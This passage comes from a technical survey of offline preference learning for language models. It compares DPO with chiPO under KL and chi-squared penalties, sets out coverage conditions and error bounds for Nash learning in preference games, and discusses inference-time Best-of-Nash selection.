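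A two-step example shows the difficulty. The agent chooses X or X' and then Y or Y', but the dataset contains only the trajectories X–Y' and X'–Y, equally often. Each action appears in half the trajectories, so the single-step ratio for the target X–Y is 2. Suppose the two trajectories tie. This is equally consistent with X and Y each earning a reward of 1 and the other actions 0, or with X' and Y' each earning 1 and the others 0. The best policy is X–Y in the first case and X'–Y' in the second, and more comparisons of the same two trajectories can't distinguish the cases. Observing the reward after each step would distinguish them immediately.

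If the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm also keeps a set of plausible transition models. This adds a second error term, but single-step coverage is enough to control it, because the dataset records every transition separately.

Zhan and colleagues also analyse evaluators who compare single actions by the long-term reward each would lead to. Single-step coverage is then enough for the reward too, and α depends on the largest difference that one action can make, which is often much smaller than the range of total rewards. But the evaluators must judge actions by their consequences under the best possible continuation, which may be harder than comparing two finished trajectories. The theorem also requires the dataset to include every available action in the states that the best policy visits.

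The main obstacle to using the general algorithm is step 3, which requires searching over policies and rewards at once, a computationally hard problem. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict set of candidates with a penalty for fitting the data badly. Developers of language models usually penalize the policy instead.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The usual penalty is the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, with weight β. Zhu and colleagues thought their analysis supported this penalty, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak. They study datasets in which the reference model wrote both responses and measure coverage by an average ratio:

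C(π) = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over y ~ π.

If a policy samples N responses from the reference model and returns the best one, its chance of returning any given response is at most N times the reference model's, so its ratio is at most N. An algorithm that competes with all targets of coverage up to 50 therefore also competes with the best of 50 samples.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If the target always gives a response that the reference model produces half the time, C is 2 and the divergence is 0.69. If the reference model produces the response once in 20,000 samples, C rises to 20,000 but the divergence rises only to 9.9. The reward model's error can grow like √C, so it can grow much faster than the KL penalty.

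Huang and colleagues use a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which equals C(π) apart from constants. Let ε be the typical error of the fitted reward differences on pairs like those in the dataset. The fitted reward can overestimate a policy's advantage over the reference model by about ε√C. After subtracting the penalty, the overestimate is at most

ε√C − βC ≤ ε²/(4β),

whatever C is. With a KL penalty, the second term would grow only logarithmically in C, and no such limit would exist. Adding the cost of penalizing the target π\* itself gives a total error of order

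ε√C(π\*) + βC(π\*) + ε²/β.

The best choice is β = ε/√C(π\*), which makes all three terms equal. Since ε shrinks like 1/√n, the error is again of order √(C/n).

The χPO algorithm changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a policy on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β ln z as the reward of a response, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y), and trains the policy so that these rewards fit the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. χPO uses β(z + ln z) instead and limits the size of reward differences. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to e²⁰ (about 500 million) times as likely as the reference model does. Under χPO's penalty, the limit is about 21, up to a constant factor.

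Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference model gives a safe response (true reward 0.5) half the time, an excellent one (1) and a bad one (0) with probability 1/(2n) each, and a useless one (0) otherwise. The only other candidate reward swaps the rewards of the excellent and bad responses. In about 13.5% of datasets, neither of these two responses appears, so both candidates fit the data equally well and the algorithm may choose the wrong one. For n = 10,000, the resulting policies are as follows.

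| β | DPO: safe | DPO: bad | χPO: safe | χPO: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 97.9% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 0.03% |

With β = 0.01, DPO almost always gives a response that nobody has evaluated. A stronger penalty prevents this in this small example, and DPO with β = 0.1 does slightly better than χPO. But β has to stay above roughly 1/(2 ln n) for n comparisons, which is 0.054 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.036 for a million. A penalty that strong also makes the policy keep giving responses that are slightly worse than the best. Huang and colleagues construct a more complicated example in which DPO's error shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's, even with the best β for each.

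Their theorem's error bound includes a factor of e^(2R) for rewards between 0 and R, whereas the factor 1/α in the bound by Zhan and colleagues is only about e^R. The best β also depends on the target's coverage, which the engineer may not know. Setting β without knowing it gives an error of order C/√n instead of √(C/n), making the error about seven times as large when C = 50.

In an experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline.

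| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which uses the standard setting, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO does better when training runs too long or β is too small. However, χPO adds a second penalty to the KL term, so the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, and the lower rows partly compare a strong penalty with a weak one. The results suggest that χPO is easier to tune, but they don't show that it produces a better model than well-tuned DPO.

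### When the penalty is part of the goal

A result from later in 2025 seems to contradict this. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that an algorithm with a KL penalty doesn't need pessimism. It can fit a Bradley–Terry reward, optimize it as if it were correct, and reach error ε with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε².

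The two papers measure success differently. Huang and colleagues compare policies by reward alone, while Wu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the score. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal under that score gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times as often as the reference model does. A dataset that covers the reference model therefore covers all of these policies too, at a cost that depends on β. The theorem requires

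n ≥ (6/β) e^(2/β + 1) C ln(|R|/δ)/ε,

where |R| is the number of candidate rewards and C is 1 if the reference model wrote both responses in every pair. With β = 1, the factor in front of C is about 120. With the β of 0.05 that is common for DPO, it is about 8 × 10¹⁹.

Making the penalty small doesn't solve this for an engineer who cares only about reward. Suppose the target always gives a response that the reference model produces half the time. Its penalty is 0.69β, which stays below 0.1 only if β is at most about 0.14. At that β, the factor is over 100 million. The theorem is useful for engineers who want to stay close to the reference model for its own sake, for example to keep its writing style.

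Another option is to add a small amount of live feedback where the dataset is weak. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this, starting from recorded expert demonstrations instead of recorded comparisons. The method uses n demonstrations to narrow the search to a set of policies that very probably contains the expert's, with a radius that shrinks like 1/√n. It then uses live comparisons to choose a policy from that set, so evaluators have fewer questions to answer when there are more demonstrations.

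### Win rate against a fixed opponent

An engineer who wants to beat a fixed opponent μ can learn from a fixed dataset without a hidden reward. Suppose each record contains a first response y from ρ, a second response y' from μ, and a result o, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. If the two responses are independent given the prompt, o is an unbiased sample of the win-probability reward r_μ(y), as with live feedback. The engineer can therefore delete y' and treat (y, o) as an ordinary response-reward pair.

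The result o lies between 0 and 1, so the lower-confidence-bound argument applies without any change. For any target response y with coverage ratio C, the learned response ŷ satisfies

r_μ(y) − r_μ(ŷ) ≤ √( 2C ln(2K/δ) / n ), approximately.

The guarantee doesn't involve the slope of the link function, and the preferences may contain cycles. It also allows for responses missing from the dataset, whose probabilities IPO's loss leaves undetermined. A missing response has no finite lower bound, so the algorithm never chooses it. With many prompts, an engineer can replace the averages with a class of functions that predict r_μ from the prompt and response, and keep every function that fits the results almost as well as the best one.

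In longer tasks, a dataset that covers single steps is enough if evaluators judge only the final state. If they judge the whole trajectory, the dataset must cover whole trajectories.

The argument fails if someone other than the intended opponent wrote the second responses. In the A, B, C cycle, records of A against B would overstate how well A does against C. If another policy ν wrote the second responses, the engineer can correct for this by multiplying each result by a weight:

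w(y') = μ(y')/ν(y').

The average of w(y')o over y' ~ ν is then r_μ(y) again. But the weighted result can be as large as W = max over y' of μ(y')/ν(y'), and its variance can be as large as W. The leading term of the error becomes

√( C W ln(K/δ) / n ), up to a constant.

For example, if ν answers B 90% of the time and C 10%, and μ always answers C, then W is 10. The weights are 0 for comparisons with B and 10 for comparisons with C, so only a tenth of the dataset contributes. A coverage ratio of 2 with W = 25 is about as bad as a ratio of 50 with the right opponent. If μ gives a response that ν never gives, W is infinite and no weighting can make up for the missing comparisons.

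The correction also requires the probabilities of each second response under both policies. An engineer can't compute these for human writers or for models that return only text. Using a fitted Bradley–Terry reward doesn't require these probabilities.

| | Hidden reward | Fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | highest expected reward | highest win rate against μ |
| Preferences | must follow a known link function | can be anything, including cyclic |
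| Coverage needed | the target's outputs, relative to a reference | the target's outputs, and μ's outputs if someone else wrote the second responses |
| Error | (1/α) √(C/n) | √(C/n), or √(CW/n) with reweighting |
| Dependence on the link function | number of comparisons grows with 1/α² | none |

The better choice depends partly on whether 1/α² or W is smaller. With rewards between 0 and 5, the 1/α² factor in the hidden-reward bound is 23,000, so even a badly mismatched opponent could require fewer comparisons. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is only 26, and an opponent with W = 100 would require more comparisons.

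In both columns, the dataset only needs to cover one good policy, because the reward function stays the same when the learner's policy changes. Huang and colleagues prove that covering only the von Neumann winner is not enough in a game, where the opponent can switch to a response that the dataset barely contains.

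## Learning from a fixed dataset when preferences form a game

With general preferences, a dataset can cover the von Neumann winner well and still not contain enough information to find it.

### Three worlds that fit the same data

For example, suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset compares A with B as often as we like, and they tie, but it never includes C. Three different sets of preferences, or worlds, fit this dataset equally well. The last column gives the duality gap of a policy that plays A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c.

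| World | C against A | C against B | Winner inside the data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tie | C always wins | always A | b |
| 2 | C always wins | tie | always B | a |
| 3 | C always loses | C always loses | any mixture of A and B | c |

In World 1, the best opponent always plays C. C ties with A and with itself and beats B, so the opponent scores a/2 + b + c/2 = 1/2 + b/2. The gap is twice this score minus 1, which is b. In World 2, A and B swap roles. In World 3, the best opponent never plays C and scores 1/2 + c/2.

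The three gaps add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. An algorithm can't adapt to the right world, because the data look the same in all three, however many comparisons of A with B they include. Its best strategy is to play each response a third of the time, and even then some opponent beats it in two-thirds of comparisons, whichever world is real.

Yet every world has a winner in the data, and the coverage ratio is only 2 if A and B each make up half the responses. The pessimistic algorithm for scalar rewards would never play C, because the data contain no evidence that C is good. But if c = 0, then a + b = 1, and the gap is at least 1/2 in at least one of World 1 and World 2. Never playing C makes the worst case worse, because an opponent can still play it.

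A guarantee for scalar rewards compares the learned policy only with policies that the data cover, but an equilibrium policy must not lose to any opponent, even one the data don't cover.

Worlds 1 and 2 would also be impossible if preferences came from a hidden reward. If A and B tied, they would have the same reward, so C would have to do equally well against both. Under general preferences, two responses can tie with each other and do very differently against a third, so we can't compare A with B to learn how either does against C.

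### Covering every deviation from the equilibrium

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out what a dataset must contain. They study games with several steps in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A dataset covers a pair of policies (μ, ν) if it can contain every combination of a state and two actions that the pair can produce. If (μ\*, ν\*) is a Nash equilibrium, there are three levels of coverage:

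- Single-strategy coverage: the dataset covers (μ\*, ν\*).
- Unilateral coverage: the dataset covers (μ\*, ν) for every ν, and (μ, ν\*) for every μ.
- Uniform coverage: the dataset covers every state and every pair of actions.

In World 1, the winner "always A" has unilateral coverage if the dataset compares A with both B and C, even if it never compares B with C. If there are 1,000 responses and the winner always gives the same one, unilateral coverage requires 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs. If the winner mixes three responses, coverage requires 2,994 pairs. In the A, B, C cycle from the background section, the winner uses all three responses, so coverage requires every pair.

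Cui and Du use a one-step game with two actions per player to prove that unilateral coverage can't be weakened. The table gives player 1's payoff, which player 2 tries to minimize. The dataset contains every pair of actions except one.

| | player 2 plays b₁ | player 2 plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 plays a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| player 1 plays a₂ | missing | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if the missing payoff is 0 and (a₂, b₂) if it is 1. The dataset contains both pairs and lacks only one deviation from each. But for any policies the players choose, their duality gaps in the two possible games add up to at least 0.5, so one gap is at least 0.25 however large the dataset.

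This game doesn't have the symmetry of a preference game, in which both players have the same options and M[τ, τ'] + M[τ', τ] = 1. Huang and colleagues therefore constructed a separate counterexample for preferences. The winner there has a coverage ratio of at most 2, and the algorithm knows that the true preference function is one of two candidates. Every algorithm still has an expected gap of at least 1/16 for one of the candidates. (Their paper gives 1/8 because its payoffs range from −1 to 1.) The three-world example uses one more candidate but gives a larger gap.

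### Lower bounds for one player, upper bounds for the other

With unilateral coverage, an equilibrium can be found. Cui and Du call their algorithm Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration. It works backwards from the last step of the game:

1. Estimate the payoff and the transition probabilities for each state and pair of actions from the records of that step.
2. For each state, make two payoff tables. In one, subtract a margin of error from every estimated payoff. In the other, add it. The margin is larger for combinations with fewer records.
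3. Solve each table as a small game. Take player 1's policy from the table of lower bounds and player 2's policy from the table of upper bounds.
4. Use the values of the two games as the future payoffs for the previous step, and repeat.

Both players use pessimistic estimates of the payoff. Player 1 tries to maximize the payoff, so its estimates are low, while Player 2 tries to minimize it, so its estimates are high.

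In a one-step preference game the two tables mirror each other, so one is enough, and the guarantee has a short proof. Let M̂[y, y'] be the share of recorded comparisons that y won against y', let b(y, y') be the margin of error, and let L = M̂ − b. Choose the policy π̂ with the best worst-case score in L. If every margin holds, then

min M[π̂, y'] ≥ min L[π̂, y'] ≥ min L[π\*, y'] ≥ 1/2 − 2 max b(π\*, y'),

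where each minimum and maximum is over the opponent's response y', and b(π\*, y') averages b(y, y') over y ~ π\*. The gap is 1 minus twice the worst score, so

DGap(π̂) ≤ 4 max b(π\*, y').

The right-hand side depends only on comparisons between the winner's responses and those of each opponent, the pairs that unilateral coverage requires. Suppose one of ten responses beats all the others, and the dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between it and each of the others. With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.061 for each pair and a gap of at most 0.24. If one of the nine pairs is missing, the bound rises to at least 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

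For games with H steps, S states, and A and B actions for the two players, the refined version of the algorithm has a duality gap of at most

Õ( √(C S A B H³/n) )

after n recorded episodes, provided n is at least C S A B H⁴. Here C is the largest ratio between how often an equilibrium policy, paired with any opponent, produces a combination of state and actions and how often that combination occurs in the dataset. The factor C S H³ can't be improved, but Cui and Du leave open whether AB is necessary. It disappears if the players move in turn, as in the Stackelberg game, because the equilibrium then doesn't have to randomize. For a single prompt, the short proof above replaces AB with the number of responses that the winner uses.

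In the scalar case, the ratio C can be as low as 1, if the dataset contains only the target. In a one-step game with K responses, it is at least K, because the dataset's records are split among all K possible opponents. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound is useful only if the preferences have some structure that lets the learner generalize from one pair to another.

The theorem also doesn't extend directly to longer preference problems. In the two-copy game from the section on adversarial learners, each state describes both players' copies, so this algorithm produces policies that depend on both. The preference game doesn't allow a player's policy to depend on the opponent's copy.

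### What survives against covered opponents

A dataset without unilateral coverage still supports a weaker guarantee. Suppose that a reference model π_ref wrote both responses in every record. Let C(π) be the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over y ~ π, the same measure of coverage as in the previous section, and let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error of a fitted preference function M̂ on pairs from the reference model. For any two policies,

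|M̂[π, π'] − M[π, π']| ≤ ε √( C(π) C(π') ),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Now allow both players only policies whose coverage is at most C, and solve the fitted game. The players have the same options, so the solution π̂ scores at least 1/2 against every allowed opponent according to M̂. Its true score is therefore

M[π̂, π'] ≥ 1/2 − Cε for every π' with coverage at most C.

So the policy resists every opponent that the data cover, including any opponent that samples up to C responses from the reference model and picks one by any rule. If C = 50 and ε = 0.002, no such opponent wins more than 60% of comparisons. In the three-world example, every mixture of A and B resists all covered opponents, because A and B are the only covered responses. The guarantee does not cover opponents that play response C, which causes all the difficulty in that example.

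The error grows in proportion to C, whereas with a scalar reward it grows like √C. In the game, both players can move away from the data, and the two mismatches multiply.

Huang and colleagues obtain a guarantee of this kind with an algorithm that doesn't have to search a restricted set of policies. Iterative χPO needs no new human judgments:

1. Fit a preference function to the recorded comparisons by least squares.
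2. Draw m prompts, each with two responses from the reference model. These pairs need no labels.
3. Start from the reference model. In each round, draw a response from the current policy for each prompt, and use the fitted preference function to score other responses by their chance of beating it.
4. Fit the next policy to differences between these scores, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy and χPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model.
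5. After T rounds, output an equal mixture of all the policies.

This is self-play, much like SPO, but against a fitted preference function. The χPO penalty keeps the policies where that function is reliable.

To state the guarantee, let Π_C be the set of policies whose χ² divergence from the reference model is at most C for every prompt. Let subopt(π̂, C) be the difference between what the best opponent of all achieves against π̂ and what the best opponent in Π_C achieves. Ignoring constants, with probability at least 1 − δ the duality gap of π̂ is at most

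min over C ≥ 1 of { subopt(π̂, C) + C ( V ln(|Π|/δ)/√m + ln(|Π||ℳ|/δ)/√n ) }.

Here |Π| and |ℳ| are the numbers of candidate policies and preference functions, and V bounds the size of the score differences that the policies can represent. The theorem requires ℳ to contain the true preference function and Π to contain the exact solution of every round.

A larger C leaves fewer strong opponents outside the covered set but increases the statistical error. The minimum applies automatically, so the engineer doesn't have to choose C. The gap is small if some covered opponent does nearly as well against π̂ as the best opponent overall. If every policy has divergence at most C, the first term is zero and the bound is of order C/√n. The paper says that a gap of ε then takes about C/ε² comparisons, but the theorem as printed requires C²/ε², which is 50 times as many when C = 50.

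Huang and colleagues describe their condition as much weaker than unilateral coverage. This is compatible with Cui and Du's proof that nothing weaker is enough, because the two results make different kinds of assumption. Cui and Du ask which datasets are sufficient for every game that could have produced them, while Huang and colleagues' guarantee includes the term subopt(π̂, C), which depends on the true preferences. In World 3, C is a useless opponent, so subopt is zero for any mixture of A and B and the guarantee is strong. In Worlds 1 and 2, C is the best opponent against such a mixture, so subopt can be large. The engineer gets a good policy in World 3 but cannot know that World 3 is the real one.

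### Games with a KL penalty

Most other offline results solve the penalized game from the background section. Player 1's payoff is

M[π₁, π₂] − β KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave an early offline guarantee for this game in *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback under General KL-Regularized Preference*. Their pessimistic method constructs a preference function that, with high probability, is below the true one everywhere, then uses it to solve the penalized game. The only error is how much this function underestimates the equilibrium policy's performance against one particular opponent. With unilateral coverage, the error shrinks like 1/√n. Huang and colleagues point out that the algorithm is impractical because it must search jointly over policies and a set of plausible preference functions.

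Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, show that the penalized game can be solved without pessimism. Their algorithm fits a preference function by least squares and solves the game as if the fit were exact. It still requires unilateral coverage, which they measure with a coefficient C that depends on the class of candidate preference functions. For each pair of responses, they take the largest possible ratio between two candidates' disagreement on that pair and their typical disagreement on the dataset. C is the average of this squared ratio when one player follows the equilibrium policy and the other follows the policy that makes this average largest. With a suitable class of candidates, C can stay small even if most pairs never occur in the data.

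The duality gap of the penalized game is then at most of order

(1/β + 1/β³) C ln(|ℳ|/δ)/n.

The error shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n because the KL penalty makes it proportional to the square of the mistake in the payoffs, and the squared error of a least-squares fit shrinks like 1/n. With the penalty, each player's best response is a smooth function of the payoffs, so a small mistake moves the policy slightly away from the maximum of a smooth objective, where the loss grows with the square of the distance.

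The other reason is that only errors in M̂ for match-ups where one player follows the equilibrium policy affect the learned policies, and unilateral coverage controls those errors. When both players deviate from the equilibrium together, the effects of errors cancel, because an error that raises one player's payoff lowers the other's by the same amount.

Solving the game exactly may be slow, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse a self-play version that makes small updates, each time pulling the policies back towards the reference model. Its last policy converges, unlike that of Hedge on the cycle. After T updates, the additional error is of order 1/(β√T). The updates require no new comparisons.

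Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that unilateral coverage is circular. It depends on the equilibrium, so an engineer would have to know the answer to check whether the data are good enough to find it. They instead require the dataset to cover the reference model paired with every possible opponent, which an engineer can check in advance. For two players, the error in the penalized game is of order

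(1/β) e^(2/β) C ln(|ℳ|/δ)/n.

The simpler condition introduces the exponential factor. At equilibrium, each player can give a response up to about e^(1/β) times as often as the reference model does, so data that covers the reference model can cover the equilibrium policies less well by that same factor. With β = 0.1, the factor in front of C is about 5 billion. C can also be large. If the reference model wrote both responses, C is 1 divided by the smallest probability the model gives to any response.

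Their theorem covers games with any number of players and any payoffs. Finding a Nash equilibrium can be intractable in such games, so they also give a faster method for finding coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate their random choices, but the error of this method shrinks only like 1/√n. A two-player preference game doesn't need this compromise because it is constant-sum, and computers can solve constant-sum games efficiently.

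### How much the penalty hides

A model can have a small gap in the penalized game and a large one in the original game. Suppose the reference model answers A and B 49.95% of the time each and C 0.1% of the time. In World 1, its gap in the original game is about 0.5, because an opponent who always plays C wins 75% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, its gap in the penalized game is only about 0.002. Always playing C would incur a penalty of 0.1 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.69, far more than the 0.25 the opponent would gain, so the best penalized opponent plays C only about 1% of the time. If the reference model never gave C, the penalty for playing it would be infinite, and the penalized game would be the same in all three worlds.

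This may be acceptable if the engineer wants to stay close to the reference model anyway. Otherwise, we can translate the guarantee back. If a policy π̂ has a gap of at most g in the penalized game, then for every opponent π',

M[π̂, π'] ≥ 1/2 − g − β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Again, the policy resists opponents close to the data. For an opponent who always gives a response that the reference model produces once in 1,000 samples, the last term is 6.9β. With β = 0.1, the bound guarantees no minimum win rate. With β = 0.01, it guarantees that the policy wins at least 43% of comparisons, minus g. But lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor 1/β + 1/β³ in the bound for g from about a thousand to about a million.

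Balancing the two errors requires lowering β as the dataset grows. If C stays fixed, the best balance gives a total error of order n^(−1/4) in the original game, which is worse than the pessimistic algorithm's 1/√n. The 1/n rate is therefore valuable only when the penalized game is the real target.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the KL penalty and brings back a form of pessimism. Its policy maximizes the worst-case payoff over all opponents and all preference functions near an estimate. The opponent and the preference function are hard to optimize together, so the algorithm solves an approximate version of the problem. Its error shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, a measure of computing time rather than data.

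Their set of preference functions puts a single limit on the total deviation over all pairs, regardless of how often evaluators compared each pair. In the three-world example, suppose the estimate is 1/2 for every pair. A limit of 1.39 is just large enough to include all three worlds, but it also includes preferences in which A always beats B, although a large dataset shows that they tie. A separate margin for each pair, as in the table of lower bounds, avoids unnecessary caution about comparisons that the data have already settled.

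### Choosing a Nash policy at inference time

A developer who can't retrain a model can still choose among its answers. The usual method, best-of-N sampling, draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replace the reward with a preference model trained beforehand. Their method, Best-of-Nash, works on one prompt at a time:

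1. Draw N responses from the base model.
2. Have the preference model estimate the win probability for every pair.
3. Compute the von Neumann winner of this N-by-N game with linear programming.
4. Draw the answer from the resulting probabilities.

The goal is to solve the original game, without a penalty. Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base model, and let C be the largest coverage of any policy, which is 1 divided by the smallest probability the base model gives any response. If N is at least 4C ln(2/ε), the duality gap is at most 3εC. A faster variant, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated small updates and has a gap of at most 5εC.

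No method can do much better in the worst case. Hosseini and colleagues construct problems in which every algorithm has a gap of at least εC/(2√2). In these problems, the preference model slightly favours one response over all the others, and the algorithm can't determine whether that response is the best or narrowly loses to one of its rivals. With a scalar reward, the error is of order ε√C, where C is the coverage of the target policy alone. Poor coverage is therefore more harmful in a game, because the error grows faster with C and C has to account for every possible response.

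The bound is demanding even for small problems. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.3 and requires 212 samples, or about 22,000 pairwise estimates for one prompt. If the base model gives some response once in a million samples, C is at least a million. The theorem also takes ε as given. If the preference model's error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training comparisons, the gap is of order C/√n, as it is for Iterative χPO when every policy has bounded divergence.

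In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt and had another language model compare the chosen response with a reference response. Ties counted as half a win.

| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

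On TLDR, both methods roughly matched the model fine-tuned with DPO. Each result comes from 100 prompts, so the standard error is up to 5 percentage points, and the differences between the two methods could be noise. The gains over the base model are clearer, but they don't show that the chosen answers are hard to beat.

### Comparing the guarantees

C stands for a different ratio in almost every row of this table, so the rates alone don't show which method needs the least data.

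| Result | Game | What the data must cover | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du | original | the winner against every opponent | √(C S A B H³/n) |
| Huang and colleagues | original | a near-best opponent of the learned policy | C/√n, plus the advantage of uncovered opponents |
| Ye and colleagues | penalized | the equilibrium policy against every opponent | 1/√n |
| Zhang and colleagues | penalized | the equilibrium policy against every opponent | (1/β + 1/β³) C/n |
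| Chen and Zhang | penalized | the reference model against every opponent | (1/β) e^(2/β) C/n |
| Hosseini and colleagues | original | every possible response | εC |

An engineer usually can't check in advance whether a dataset covers an unknown winner, but can check the learned policy. In a one-step problem, let w be the policy's worst score in the table of lower bounds. If the margins of error hold, the policy's duality gap is at most 1 − 2w, whatever the dataset covers. A good policy can fail this test for lack of evidence, but a bad one very rarely passes.

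The test also shows which opponent needs more data. It is the one with the lowest bound, which is C in the three-world example. Two low-regret learners with live feedback would try C on their own. An engineer who can buy a few more labels can tell the worlds apart with ten comparisons of C with A, because C wins about half in World 1, all in World 2 and none in World 3. If World 1 is the real one, about 3,800 comparisons of A with each of the other two responses are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that "always A" has a gap of at most 0.1.
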